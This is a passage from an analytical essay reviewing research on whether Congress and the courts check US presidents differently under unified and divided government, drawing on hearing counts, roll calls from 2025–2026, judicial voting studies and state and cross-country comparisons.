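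Some of the harshest investigators of those years belonged to the president's party. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both Democrats, led hostile inquiries into agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had set up. J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, questioned Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. All three chaired committees and disagreed with their president on policy. Elinson had this combination in mind when he argued that factions inside a party can check its own president, but polarisation removes the disagreement within the party.

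Drutman (2018), in *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, argues that the important congressional checks on presidents all came under divided government. His examples include Watergate and the Iran-Contra hearings of 1987, on the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. His claim fits the last few decades better than the whole record. He leaves out Teapot Dome, the oil-lease scandal of the 1920s, which a Republican-majority Senate investigated under Republican presidents. Thomas Walsh, a Democrat, led the questioning, but he needed the votes of dissident Republicans to get started.

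MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted days of oversight hearings from 1947 to 2010, including routine supervision of agencies as well as investigations. A chamber averaged 292 days of these hearings a year. After adjusting for the size of government, the length of the session and other factors, their estimates imply that a chamber facing a president of the other party held about 46% more hearing days than one that had shared the president's party for some time. The difference is substantial, but committees still supervise agencies when their own party holds the White House.

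### The House, the Senate and the voters

Parker and Dull found the effect of divided government in the House but not in the Senate. One possible reason is that House members face voters every two years, while a senator may be five years from the next election. Lowande and Peck (2015), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, tested whether elections motivate members to investigate by comparing the Senate before and after 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment moved the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters. The House, which voters had always elected, serves as a comparison.

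Lowande and Peck collected 353 investigations of alleged misconduct or gross inefficiency in the executive branch between 1789 and 1927. They estimated how much divided government raised the chance that a chamber would investigate a given department in a given year. In the Senate, the increase was 1 percentage point before the Seventeenth Amendment, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 23 points afterwards. In the House, it was 5 points before and 26 after. They also ran the estimate without the years before 1893, when there was much less government to investigate. The pre-amendment increase was then 13 points in the House and still about zero in the Senate.

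If this result is right, Madison's two requirements work against each other. He wanted the two chambers elected in different ways so that they would be independent, but senators were not especially eager to investigate an opposing president until they answered to the same voters as the House. The evidence is thin, however. Between 1913 and 1926 only one Congress, that of 1919 to 1921, faced a president of the other party. It sat just after the First World War, when there was a great deal to investigate because departments had spent enormous sums in a hurry. The House's figure also rose after 1913, though its members were elected the same way as before. Lowande and Peck also analysed the total number of investigations per year and found no clear effect of divided government on the Senate in either period.

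### Investigating the previous president

MacDonald and McGrath also examined what happened to hearings from 1947 to 2010 when divided government ended. If the party that already controlled a chamber won the presidency, that chamber held about a third more days of oversight hearings over the next two years than it did under long-standing unified government. This increase was statistically indistinguishable from the one that divided government produced.

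MacDonald and McGrath argue that during this burst of hearings the committees were working on the previous president's policies. If so, the burst is not the counterexample to Levinson and Pildes that it appears to be. In 1993, for example, Democrats in Congress had spent 12 years objecting to decisions by Republican appointees. Democrats now ran the agencies too, and committees could use hearings to help them reverse those decisions without passing a law. Two findings support this reading. The burst was larger when the other party had held the presidency for longer. The model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after four years of the other party and more than 625 after 12. Between 1999 and 2011, committees in newly unified periods also concentrated on agencies whose outlook was close to their own, whereas committees hoping to embarrass officials would have picked the other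 agencies.

Hearings of this kind can be useful, but they don't check the sitting president, so counting them overstates how much oversight Congress does under unified government.

The same problem affects counts by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, of the hearings House committees held and the public letters they sent demanding information between 2019 and 2022. Democrats held the House for all four years, first under the Republican president Donald Trump and then under the Democrat Joe Biden. *Divided Government, Disruptive President* (Reynolds and Gode) covers the first two years, and *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) adds the second two.

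| House under Democratic control | 2019–20, Trump | 2021–22, Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings overseeing the executive | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all committee letters | 63% | 32% |
| Share of witnesses at oversight hearings who came from federal agencies | 43% | 51% |

Hearings fell by a fifth under Biden, and oversight letters by about two-thirds. The pandemic distorts both figures, because in 2020 committees couldn't easily meet and wrote letters instead. Reynolds and Gode recorded 261 oversight hearings in 2019 and 144 in 2020, while letters rose from 541 to 780. But in 2019, before the pandemic, nearly two-thirds of committee letters were already about oversight of the executive, twice the share under Biden.

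Some of the remaining oversight in 2021 and 2022 was also about Trump. A special committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 sent over 30% of the House's oversight letters in 2021, although it published its first ones only in late August. Its subjects were largely Trump and his former officials. Without those letters, the Democrats' scrutiny of their own president would appear even more limited. However, the share of hearings devoted to oversight was 21% in both 2019 and 2022, so committees eventually returned to supervising agencies at about the same rate.

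These counts cover only Democrats. The evidence for Republicans is more anecdotal but suggests the same pattern. Kriner and Schickler's Good Authority article describes the early congressional inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 election, conducted while Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. The Senate's investigating committee had no full-time staff on the case until shortly before they wrote. Devin Nunes, the Republican in charge of the House inquiry, had secretly met with the White House, which he was investigating, to share intelligence.

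### What a hearing costs the president

A hearing has no legal force against a president, so its value as a check depends on whether people object to what it reveals. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 hearings between 1953 and 2006 that contained a specific allegation of executive-branch misconduct. They compared the number of hearing days in each month with the president's approval rating, adjusting for the economy, war casualties and major events. Going from no hearing days to 20 in a month lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as a large fall in consumer confidence. Another 9,761 oversight hearings, which alleged no misconduct, had no measurable effect on approval.

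A loss of 2.5 points is small, but losses can build up. In the model, 86% of a change in approval carries over to the next month, so a single loss of 2.5 points shrinks to about 1 point after six months. Six consecutive months with 20 hearing days each would lower approval by 10 to 11 points. Few presidents have faced so many hearings for so long, since the average month had nine hearing days.

Unpopular presidents also attract investigations, so some of the relationship could run in the opposite direction. To address this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session each month. More days in session allow more hearings, and they saw no other reason for session length to affect the president's popularity. That assumption may not hold, because members of a Congress in session also attack the president in debates and reject his bills. The method would attribute any resulting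 loss of approval to the hearings.

Hearings lowered presidential approval by about the same amount under unified and divided government, though the estimate of the difference is too imprecise to rule out a moderate gap. Similar effects don't show that members of the president's party investigate equally well, because they may act only when a scandal is too big to avoid, and such a scandal would have hurt the president with or without a hearing.

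To separate the effect of a hearing from that of the scandal itself, Kriner and Schickler ran a survey experiment on 1,167 American adults, recruited online, in April 2011, when Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House. Everyone read that the Environmental Protection Agency under President Barack Obama had prepared new rules on greenhouse gases. One group read nothing more. The other three also read an accusation that the administration had abused its regulatory powers, which differed only in its source: a Democratic-led Senate committee, a Republican-led House committee or "some political observers".

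Among people who read no accusation, 48% approved of Obama's performance. Approval was 8 points lower when the Democratic committee was investigating and 5.5 points lower when the Republican one was, though chance could more easily explain the second drop. When unnamed observers made the same charge, approval was 47%, almost the same as with no accusation. Democrats in the sample did not react to the Republican committee, but Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted about equally to the Democratic one.

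The participants were young, with a median age of 28, and only 16% called themselves Republicans. They gave their opinions right after reading one short article, without hearing a response from the White House. Still, the pattern makes sense, because accusing a president of one's own party is risky, so readers take the accusation more seriously. The logic of Tirole's model suggests that a president should therefore offer the most for the silence of a committee chair from the president's own party, who already has the least reason to speak.

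### Public opinion as the real restraint

Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Madison's checks no longer do much to restrain presidents. In their account, Congress is too slow to manage a crisis and usually responds by giving the executive broad powers, and judges are reluctant to second-guess how the executive uses them. They argued that public opinion and elections still limit what presidents can get away with, because presidents need voters and allies to trust them. To look trustworthy, a president may voluntarily accept outside scrutiny or appoint members of the other party.

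The approval findings support part of this. Hearings hurt presidents by lowering their public approval, so the force of a hearing depends on public opinion. But the experiment suggests that public opinion doesn't work independently of Congress, because the same accusation had almost no effect until a committee took it up. If that holds outside the experiment, the party that controls the committees can partly control how much public opinion constrains the president. Unified government would then weaken both restraints, the rivalry between branches that Madison relied on and the public opinion that Posner and Vermeule rely on.

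A fall in approval restrains a president only if it changes what he does. The Monkey Cage's *What can House Democrats accomplish with their new oversight and investigative powers?* (2018), also by Kriner and Schickler, gives examples of presidents changing course. In 1976, after a Senate committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, Gerald Ford banned political assassinations by executive order, hoping to head off stricter laws. In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan retreated on environmental deregulation after House hearings about favours to industry at the Environmental Protection Agency.

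In both cases the president's opponents ran the investigating chamber, but Kriner and Schickler found that presidents were more likely to give way when some members of their own party joined the criticism. They doubted that many Republicans would criticize Trump. They did credit Congress with one success under unified government. In 2017 a Republican Congress imposed sanctions on Russia over Trump's objections, and they thought it probably wouldn't have done so without pressure from the two chambers' intelligence inquiries, though those had been slow.

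### What the counts leave out

MacDonald (2023) notes that research on oversight has relied mostly on counts of hearing days. These counts give a day spent on a serious abuse the same weight as a day spent on a trivial one. In 2005 the Democrat Henry Waxman complained that a Republican-controlled House committee had taken five hours of testimony on the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, while the House had heard 140 hours on whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list. Waxman had an interest in the comparison, but hours do give some idea of a committee's effort. Brookings' *Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (2016), a study of 100 major investigations between 1945 and 2012, assessed their quality directly and found that divided government neither guarantees a good investigation nor prevents one.

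Good investigations also need staff. McGrath (2012), using data from 1947 to 2006, found that committees held more hearings when they disagreed with an agency on policy and when hearings took fewer resources. Reynolds and Maehr cite other work in which the effect of divided government disappears in committees with few staff. A party that wants to check the president may therefore do little because it lacks the staff to read the documents.

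Counts of investigations show little about why majorities open them, and it's unclear how much the motive matters. Parker argues that majorities investigate to protect their party's brand, so they go on "fishing" expeditions against opposing presidents and protect friendly ones. Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests that a biased investigator can still be useful. The House inquiry into the 2012 attack on American officials in Benghazi was both biased and useful. It found little evidence of wrongdoing in the attack itself but came across Hillary Clinton's private email server almost by accident.

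A committee can share interests other than party with the officials it oversees. Parker and Dull's *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013) found that "distributive" House committees, whose main business is sending federal benefits to members' districts, investigated less than other committees. A member whose district depends on an agency's projects has a reason not to investigate that agency, whichever party holds the presidency.

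Restraint in advance is the hardest thing to count. As Kriner and Schickler point out, a president who expects hostile hearings may avoid actions that would lead to them. Suppose a president with a friendly Congress commits ten abuses and Congress investigates three. Another president, facing a hostile Congress, is careful and commits only four, and Congress again investigates three. The counts are identical, but the second Congress caught 75% of the abuses instead of 30% and probably prevented several more. Published counts may therefore understate the difference between unified and divided government. They could also overstate it if hostile committees spend much of their time on baseless accusations.

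### Votes on Trump's powers in 2025 and 2026

Roll calls avoid some of these problems, because every member must take a position on the same question at the same time. They also concern blocking checks more often than hearings do. In 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, Congress voted several times on whether Trump could use powers the Constitution gives to the legislature.

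Tariffs are a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Trump imposed many of his 2025 tariffs by declaring emergencies. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. The law also entitled House members to a prompt vote, but Republican leaders had passed a rule that stopped the days of the session from counting towards the deadline. In February 2026, after the rule lapsed, the House voted 219 to 211 against the Canadian tariffs, with six Republicans voting with the majority. The Supreme Court ruled the same month that the emergency law did not authorise such tariffs.

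Those Republicans were enough to win a vote on a resolution ending an emergency, but too few to override a presidential veto. Madison meant the veto as a defence against an overbearing legislature. But once Congress has given the president a power by statute, the veto protects the president's use of that power, and a bare majority can't take it back.

Congress was more compliant over spending. A 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel money it has approved, but requires him to spend it if Congress doesn't agree within 45 days. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, by 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House, with two Republicans in each chamber voting against. In late August the administration asked to cancel another $4.9 billion, which would expire at the end of the fiscal year, before the 45 days were up. Susan Collins, the Republican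 who chaired the Senate's spending committee, called this a clear violation of the law, but Congress never voted to make the administration spend the money.

On war, too, most members followed their party. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without a vote of Congress. In early March both chambers rejected resolutions to end American involvement, with nearly all Democrats and very few Republicans in favor. Members may have had reasons other than party to hold back once the president had committed troops, but Democrats faced the same situation and still supported the resolutions.

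The clearest Republican break with Trump came over the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had known Trump and many other powerful people and who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Trump opposed a bill to make the Justice Department publish the files, and the Republican leadership in the House kept it from a vote. House rules allow 218 members, a majority, to force a vote by signing a petition. Every Democrat and four Republicans signed, and the petition reached 218 signatures in November 2025. Trump then dropped his opposition. The House passed the bill by 427 to 1, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it the next day.

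The vote of 427 to 1 is a poor measure of how many Republicans would defy a president, since by then they could support the bill without defying him. The four Republicans who signed the petition are a better measure. They succeeded because their party's majority was narrow, the petition let them go around their leaders, and many Republican voters also wanted the files released. One of the four, Marjorie Taylor Greene, lost Trump's endorsement days before the vote and left Congress in January 2026. The bill was also a check that worked by exposing information, and it left a department that answers to the president in charge of publishing the files.

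The minority could do little by itself during these two years, because majorities decide what committees investigate. Rapallo (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, advised it to coordinate its staff across committees and both chambers, do more in members' districts and states, and look for Republicans willing to cooperate. The Epstein petition is an example of such cooperation. Going to court is another option, but *Political Mootness*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes how Congress's lawsuits against presidents lose force when an election brings unified government and the new majority no longer wants to pursue them.

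### A test from January 2027

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. CBS News' *Congress returns for lame-duck sprint after bruising midterm losses for GOP* (2026) reported that the results would dramatically reshape the balance of power in Washington. Trump will still be president, with the same constitutional powers, and many members of Congress will keep their seats. If officials mainly defend their party, investigations should multiply within weeks, whereas if they mainly defend their branch, Congress's treatment of him should change only modestly.

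Counting hearings before and after January would repeat the old difficulty, because Trump may behave differently once he faces hostile committees. A better comparison would record what each majority did about events from 2025 and 2026 that were public before the election, such as the withheld foreign aid, so that the conduct under investigation would be the same in both periods. Researchers would still have to allow for Democrats having had longer to collect evidence.

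The new majority will have more power to block Trump than the minority had. A Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees, and either chamber can refuse to approve money. But Democrats would still need Republican votes in both chambers to end a tariff or a war over his veto.

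## How judges rule on presidents of their own and the other party

Courts can stop a president without a two-thirds majority. One trial judge can suspend a policy within days, and the president cannot veto the order. But Levinson and Pildes warned against relying on judges when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In a passage quoted in NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they wrote that only divided government gives courts "the independence to act as a meaningful check on national majorities". Strong judicial review might be possible "only when least necessary", because Congress is already resisting the president under divided government.

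They reasoned that judges usually uphold a president's action if Congress has authorised it or silently accepted it. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. A president whose party runs Congress can get authorisation more easily and can expect fewer objections. Congress and the president can also agree to enlarge a court or narrow its jurisdiction, which neither can do alone.

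Federal judges have the life tenure and protected pay that Madison relied on to keep them independent. They also have a professional reputation to protect among lawyers and other judges, who read their opinions and notice weak arguments. Epstein and Posner (2016), in *Supreme Court Justices’ Loyalty to the President*, recall that Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman, who had appointed him, in the Steel Seizure case. But they also quote Charles Pinckney, who was at the Philadelphia convention with Madison and thought that even judges with nothing more to hope for from a president could never forget who had promoted them.

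Tenure does not affect how presidents select judges. A president can pick people who already agree with him, and they may rule his way for decades without feeling dependent on anyone. Tenure also does little to stop a government from filling a court with its own supporters, as Hungary's did after 2010.

### Loyalty on the Supreme Court, 1937–2014

Epstein and Posner tested Pinckney's suspicion on 29,264 votes that 36 justices cast in cases involving the federal government. Justices voted for the government 66% of the time while the president who appointed them was in office, and 60% of the time under other presidents. The gap was still about 5 percentage points after Epstein and Posner adjusted for the president's popularity, the ideological distance between president and justice, and other factors.

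The gap was larger among justices appointed by Democratic presidents (67% against 59%) than among those appointed by Republicans (65% against 61%), and after the adjustments the Republican gap could be due to chance. Epstein and Posner suggest that ideological commitment may leave Republican appointees less room for personal loyalty.

Part of the gap may reflect changes in justices' views over long careers rather than loyalty, since justices always serve first under the president who appointed them. William O. Douglas backed the government in 71% of his votes under Franklin Roosevelt and in 43% over more than three decades under later presidents. Epstein and Posner measured each justice's ideology by a career average, which can't fully capture a shift like that.

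A president's raw success rate is a poor measure of how friendly a court is, because it also depends on which side appealed. The government won 75% of votes when it had brought the appeal and 55% when its opponent had. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases to reverse the lower court's decision, and government lawyers can decline to appeal when they expect to lose. Barack Obama's administration won only 51% of votes, but it was defending a lower-court victory in an unusually large share of its cases.

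### Plaintiffs choose their judges

The president's opponents usually choose which district court, or trial court, hears a case. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *District Court Reform* counts nationwide injunctions, which are orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who didn't sue. It covers 2001 to 2023 and compares the party of the president whose policy the judge blocked with that of the president who appointed the judge.

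| President whose policy was blocked | Nationwide injunctions | Issued by the other party's appointees |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 6 | 50% |
| Barack Obama | 12 | 58% |
| Donald Trump, first term | 64 | 92% |
| Joe Biden, to the end of 2023 | 14 | 100% |

These percentages are weak evidence of how willing each group of judges is to block a policy, because plaintiffs seek out judges appointed by the party opposing the president. Suppose both parties' appointees grant 40% of the requests they receive, and plaintiffs take 90 out of 100 requests to the opposing party's appointees. Those judges will issue 36 of the 40 injunctions, or 90%, although they are no more willing than their colleagues to grant a request. In practice, plaintiffs sued Trump in California, where Democratic presidents had appointed two-thirds of the district judges, and sued Obama and Biden in Texas, where the balance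 was reversed.

Plaintiffs can also keep trying different judges until one grants a nationwide injunction. At least four judges declined to issue one against Biden's vaccine rule for federal contractors, but one agreed, which was enough to block the rule nationwide. A list of injunctions leaves out those refusals.

Courts issued some of the orders against Biden's vaccine rules while Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Life tenure made this possible, because judges stay in office after the party that appointed them loses its majorities. Levinson and Pildes may therefore be right that party motivates checks on a president, but wrong that courts can check a president only under divided government.

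### The record of 2025

Trump's second term produced far more cases, again under unified government. Plaintiffs were as selective as before. Democratic presidents had appointed about 70% of the judges in 322 decisions on Trump's executive orders covered by Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025).

The largest count by outcome is the *New York Times* article *Trump's 'Superstar' Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* (Schwartz and Schartz, 2026), which covers more than 500 orders on Trump's policies between 20 January and 31 December 2025. District courts ruled for the administration 25% of the time, appeals courts 51% and the Supreme Court 88%, according to Axios' summary of the results, *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026).

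In *Are Trump Judges Different?* (2026), law professor Daniel Klerman looked only at challenges to Trump's immigration policies from January to August 2025. He and the *Times* both found large differences depending on who had appointed the judge.

| Share of votes for the administration | Trump's appointees | Other Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts, all policies (Schwartz and Schartz) | 92% | 68% | 27% |
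| District and appeals courts, immigration (Klerman) | 58% | 29% | 21% |
| Supreme Court, immigration (Klerman) | 67% | 78% | 17% |

Klerman's lower-court figures rest on only 40 votes by Republican appointees, 19 by judges Trump appointed and 21 by judges other Republican presidents appointed. The figures also include district judges, who are less favourable to Trump even when he appointed them. In the *Times* count, his district appointees sided with him 55% of the time.

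Three judges in Washington, D.C. cast more than half of the votes for Trump by his appeals court appointees. They voted for him 75 times and against him 3 times. The appeals court there often kept the same judges on its emergency panel for weeks, which let lawyers time their requests. His other appeals court appointees still voted for him 87% of the time, 58 votes to 9.

The administration's high success rate on appeal doesn't by itself show bias, because appeals courts should reverse many trial rulings if plaintiffs pick the friendliest trial judges. O.H. Skinner, a former solicitor general of Arizona, told the *Times* that an even split isn't a neutral standard, because some of the lawsuits were far-fetched. These points explain why the administration did better on appeal, but not why Trump's appointees backed him so much more often than other Republicans' appointees in the same courts.

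A much larger study suggests that the difference is limited to cases like these. Appeals courts assign judges to three-member panels more or less at random, so comparing panels in the same court and year largely removes the problem of who chose the judge. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) made this comparison in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* for 32,771 panels that decided cases on all subjects between 2017 and 2025. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a conservative result about 46% of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees about 68%. Replacing another Republican president's appointee with one of Trump's made no measurable difference to the result. His appointees did dissent more often when they sat with two Democratic appointees.

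Most of those cases had nothing to do with the president's powers, and a conservative ruling is not always one that a Republican president wants. Still, Trump's appointees mostly rule like other Republican appointees in ordinary cases and differ from them when his programme is at stake. They may feel loyal to him, or, as his supporters argue, he may have chosen people who believe the Constitution gives presidents very broad authority. Judges who believe this should allow a Democratic president the same authority, so counts from a single presidency can't show which explanation is right.

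Klerman proposes ambition as a third explanation. Presidents rarely promote judges who are much over 55, because they want appointees who will serve for decades. Among Trump's lower-court appointees, those aged 55 or younger cast eight of their ten votes for the administration, while the older ones cast three of nine. Age made almost no difference among Democratic appointees, whom Trump was not going to promote.

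With so few votes, this evidence is only suggestive, and earlier research is mixed. Klerman cites one study that found a similar age gap among Republican appointees in gun cases, and another that found none among Trump's appointees in religion cases. If Klerman is right, Madison's reasoning about tenure was incomplete, because a president can still offer a better job to a judge who doesn't fear losing the current one.

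Most of Trump's early success at the Supreme Court came on emergency requests to let a policy take effect while a case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counts 21 favourable orders out of 27 between January 2025 and January 2026. The government chooses which defeats to take to the Court, and by April 2026 it had lost, at least temporarily, in roughly 250 lawsuits. The count omits requests that the justices delayed deciding, and those delays left lower-court rulings against the administration in place.

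### The tariff ruling

A ruling on Trump's tariffs, the centrepiece of his economic policy, tests the judges harder than a selected set of emergency requests. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use it to impose tariffs, taxing goods from almost every country. Importers sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that the act doesn't authorise any tariffs.

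The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts, an appointee of George W. Bush, wrote for the majority. The three Democratic appointees joined him, along with Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, two of Trump's three appointees. The third, Brett Kavanaugh, dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, whom earlier Republican presidents had appointed.

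Because tariffs fall under Congress's power to tax, the majority asked whether Congress had given presidents that power by letting them "regulate" imports. The government couldn't name any federal law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The act lists eight other things a president may do, such as investigating, blocking or prohibiting a transaction, and none of them raises revenue. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of it unconstitutional.

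Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett added that Congress must speak clearly to give away so important a power. All three had joined the Court in using the same principle to strike down Biden's cancellation of student loans. That they applied it to a Republican president as well is better evidence of independence than a single vote against Trump would be. The dissenters also had a legal argument. Kavanaugh wrote that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports, and that by the time Congress passed the act, a court had already read an earlier version of the law that way.

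The ruling came under unified government, so it is a counterexample, though a limited one, to the claim that courts can act only under divided government. The justices held that Congress had not authorised the tariffs, and Congress could still do so. Congress was also not united behind Trump, since both chambers had voted against his tariffs on Canada. Sarah Binder, a political scientist writing for Brookings, cites a survey in which more than 60% of Americans disapproved of tariffs. Levinson and Pildes would expect more deference if a cohesive majority had approved the policy by statute.

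### What the ruling changed

The importers eventually won in court. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their decisions during the appeal, so the government kept collecting the money until February 2026.

Trump attacked the justices but obeyed their ruling. He told agencies to stop collecting the tariffs on the day of the ruling, according to *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. He also announced a 10% tariff on most imports that day under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 allows temporary tariffs of up to 15% for serious problems with international payments, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). These tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

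In May the Court of International Trade ruled, two to one, that the replacement tariff was unlawful too. But *Trade court rules Trump’s replacement tariffs illegal* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the judges exempted only Washington state and the two companies that had sued from it, leaving hundreds of thousands of other importers without relief. *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws* (Datoc, 2026) reports that on 23 July, the day before the tariff expired, the administration announced new tariffs on 60 countries, this time under Section 301 of the same act and citing forced labour.

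The Supreme Court's decision cost the administration money. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reports that import taxes raised $31.4 billion in October 2025 and $22 billion in both March and April 2026. The government also had to refund importers. The decision made tariffs slower to impose, too. Section 301 requires an investigation and formal findings, so a president can't use it to threaten a country overnight, though Kari Heerman of Brookings points out that a determined administration can steer such investigations towards the result it wants. Six justices ruled against the president, and he complied, but he still decided most of the country's tariff policy without a new vote of Congress.

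### How often officials disobeyed lower courts

William Galston, also at Brookings, took Trump's acceptance of the ruling as a sign that he would obey the Supreme Court in other cases. The Trump administration has a worse record of obeying district judges. In its first 15 months, they found that it had violated a court order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31.

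These figures come from the Associated Press. *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* explains that the agency started with cases watchdog groups had compiled, then searched news reports for more and verified those against court records. Some violations are probably missing, because someone has to notice a breach and a judge has to rule on it. Legal scholars and former judges told the agency that they could recall at most a few violations in a full term of other recent presidents. The difference is large, though the comparison relies on memory.

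A looser definition gives a much higher rate. The Independent's *What order?* describes a July 2025 *Washington Post* analysis in which the administration was accused of resisting court orders in 57 of 165 cases, about 34%. The accusations included responding slowly and misrepresenting facts. Accusations are weaker evidence than a judge's findings.

The Associated Press separately counted more than 250 failures to comply in individual immigration cases, such as detaining people after a judge had ordered their release. A judge in Minnesota listed at least 96 violated orders in 74 cases from the first weeks of 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. Pompilio, in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, keeps a national list of detention cases in which officials did not fully carry out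 a specific order, including some trivial breaches such as a missed filing. The Minnesota and national lists leave out orders that officials obeyed, so neither gives a rate of noncompliance.

In the 31 lawsuits, 22 Democratic appointees and seven Republican appointees found violations, so Republican appointees made up 24% of those judges. They had decided about 30% of the executive-order cases in Above the Law's count. The two sets of cases differ, but they give little sign that Republican appointees overlooked defiance. Judge William Smith, a George W. Bush nominee, had barred the Department of Homeland Security from making states' disaster relief conditional on their help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition on some grants, to take effect if a higher court overturned his order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and an attempt to bully the states.

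In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at a conservative legal group, concludes that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". But a court order binds the government until a higher court lifts it, so a later victory doesn't show that officials obeyed in the meantime. If officials expect to win about half the time, they also have less to lose by delaying compliance.

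Appeals judges can also protect officials from the consequences of disobeying a court order. In 2025 the Trump administration flew Venezuelan immigrants to a prison in El Salvador although a judge had ordered the planes to turn around. Schwartz and Schartz report that Trump's appointees to the appeals court then delayed the judge's inquiry into what had happened for more than six months.

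## Statistical comparisons across US states and across countries

The United States has one president at a time, so it is hard to separate the effects of party control from those of the president's personality or luck. Comparing many governments reduces this problem. American states have similar constitutions but different combinations of parties in power, while countries also differ in how they appoint judges and whether voters choose the executive separately from the legislature.

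### Corruption in American states

Persson, Roland and Tabellini's models predict that officials steal less when the executive and the legislature want different things. Alt and Lassen (2005), in *Political and Judicial Checks on Corruption*, tested this in 45 states, assuming that the two branches want different things when different parties control them. They measured corruption with a survey from 1998 and 1999, in which reporters covering state governments rated their own state from 1 (least corrupt) to 7. State averages ranged from 1.5 in Colorado and the Dakotas to 5.5 in Louisiana, New Mexico and Rhode Island.

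States with divided government throughout the 1990s scored about 0.9 points lower than states with unified government throughout the decade, which is about a fifth of the gap between the cleanest and the most corrupt states. This estimate adjusts for income, education, urban population, tax revenue and Scandinavian ancestry (a rough stand-in for social trust).

The difference depended on how a state chose its supreme court. Voters directly elected the judges in 24 states. In the other 21, politicians appointed them, though in 14 of these voters later decided whether to keep them. The estimates imply these differences from a state with unified government and appointed judges:

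| Corruption score, relative to unified government with appointed judges | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed judges | 0 | −1.5 |
| Elected judges | −0.7 | −0.9 |

Alt and Lassen conclude that the two checks are substitutes, and that elected judges matter most when the governor and legislature belong to the same party. But the table also implies that, under divided government, states with elected judges are more corrupt than states with appointed ones, which their theory doesn't predict. This may be chance, since the four groups contain only 45 states in total.

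Under unified government, elected courts were clearly associated with lower corruption only when most of the judges came from the party opposing the governor. The estimated difference was 2.6 points, which is too large to take literally and probably depends on a handful of states. Appointed courts with a majority from the opposing party showed no such association. If these results are right, a judge needs both a political reason to resist the governor and a job that doesn't depend on the governor's allies.

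The main rival explanation for lower corruption under divided government is that some states have a culture of honest government, which leads voters to divide power and also keeps officials clean. Adjusting for Scandinavian ancestry is only a crude control for this. Corruption could also influence which parties voters elect, but Alt and Lassen found that corruption convictions in the 1980s did not predict divided government in the 1990s. Using reporters' opinions to measure corruption probably makes the result more convincing. Rival parties accuse each other more under divided government, so reporters there should hear about more corruption, yet they reported less.

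### Judges' independence in 71 countries

Elected judges depend on voters, whereas Madison expected permanent tenure to free judges from dependence on anyone. *Judicial Checks and Balances* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2004) examined tenure in 71 countries, excluding the former communist countries whose constitutions were changing quickly.

"Judicial Checks and Balances" scored judicial independence from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures: how long supreme court judges serve, how long the highest judges who hear cases against the administration serve, and whether past rulings count as a source of law. The United States scored 1 and Vietnam 0. A second score, for constitutional review, combined the courts' power to review laws with the difficulty of amending the constitution.

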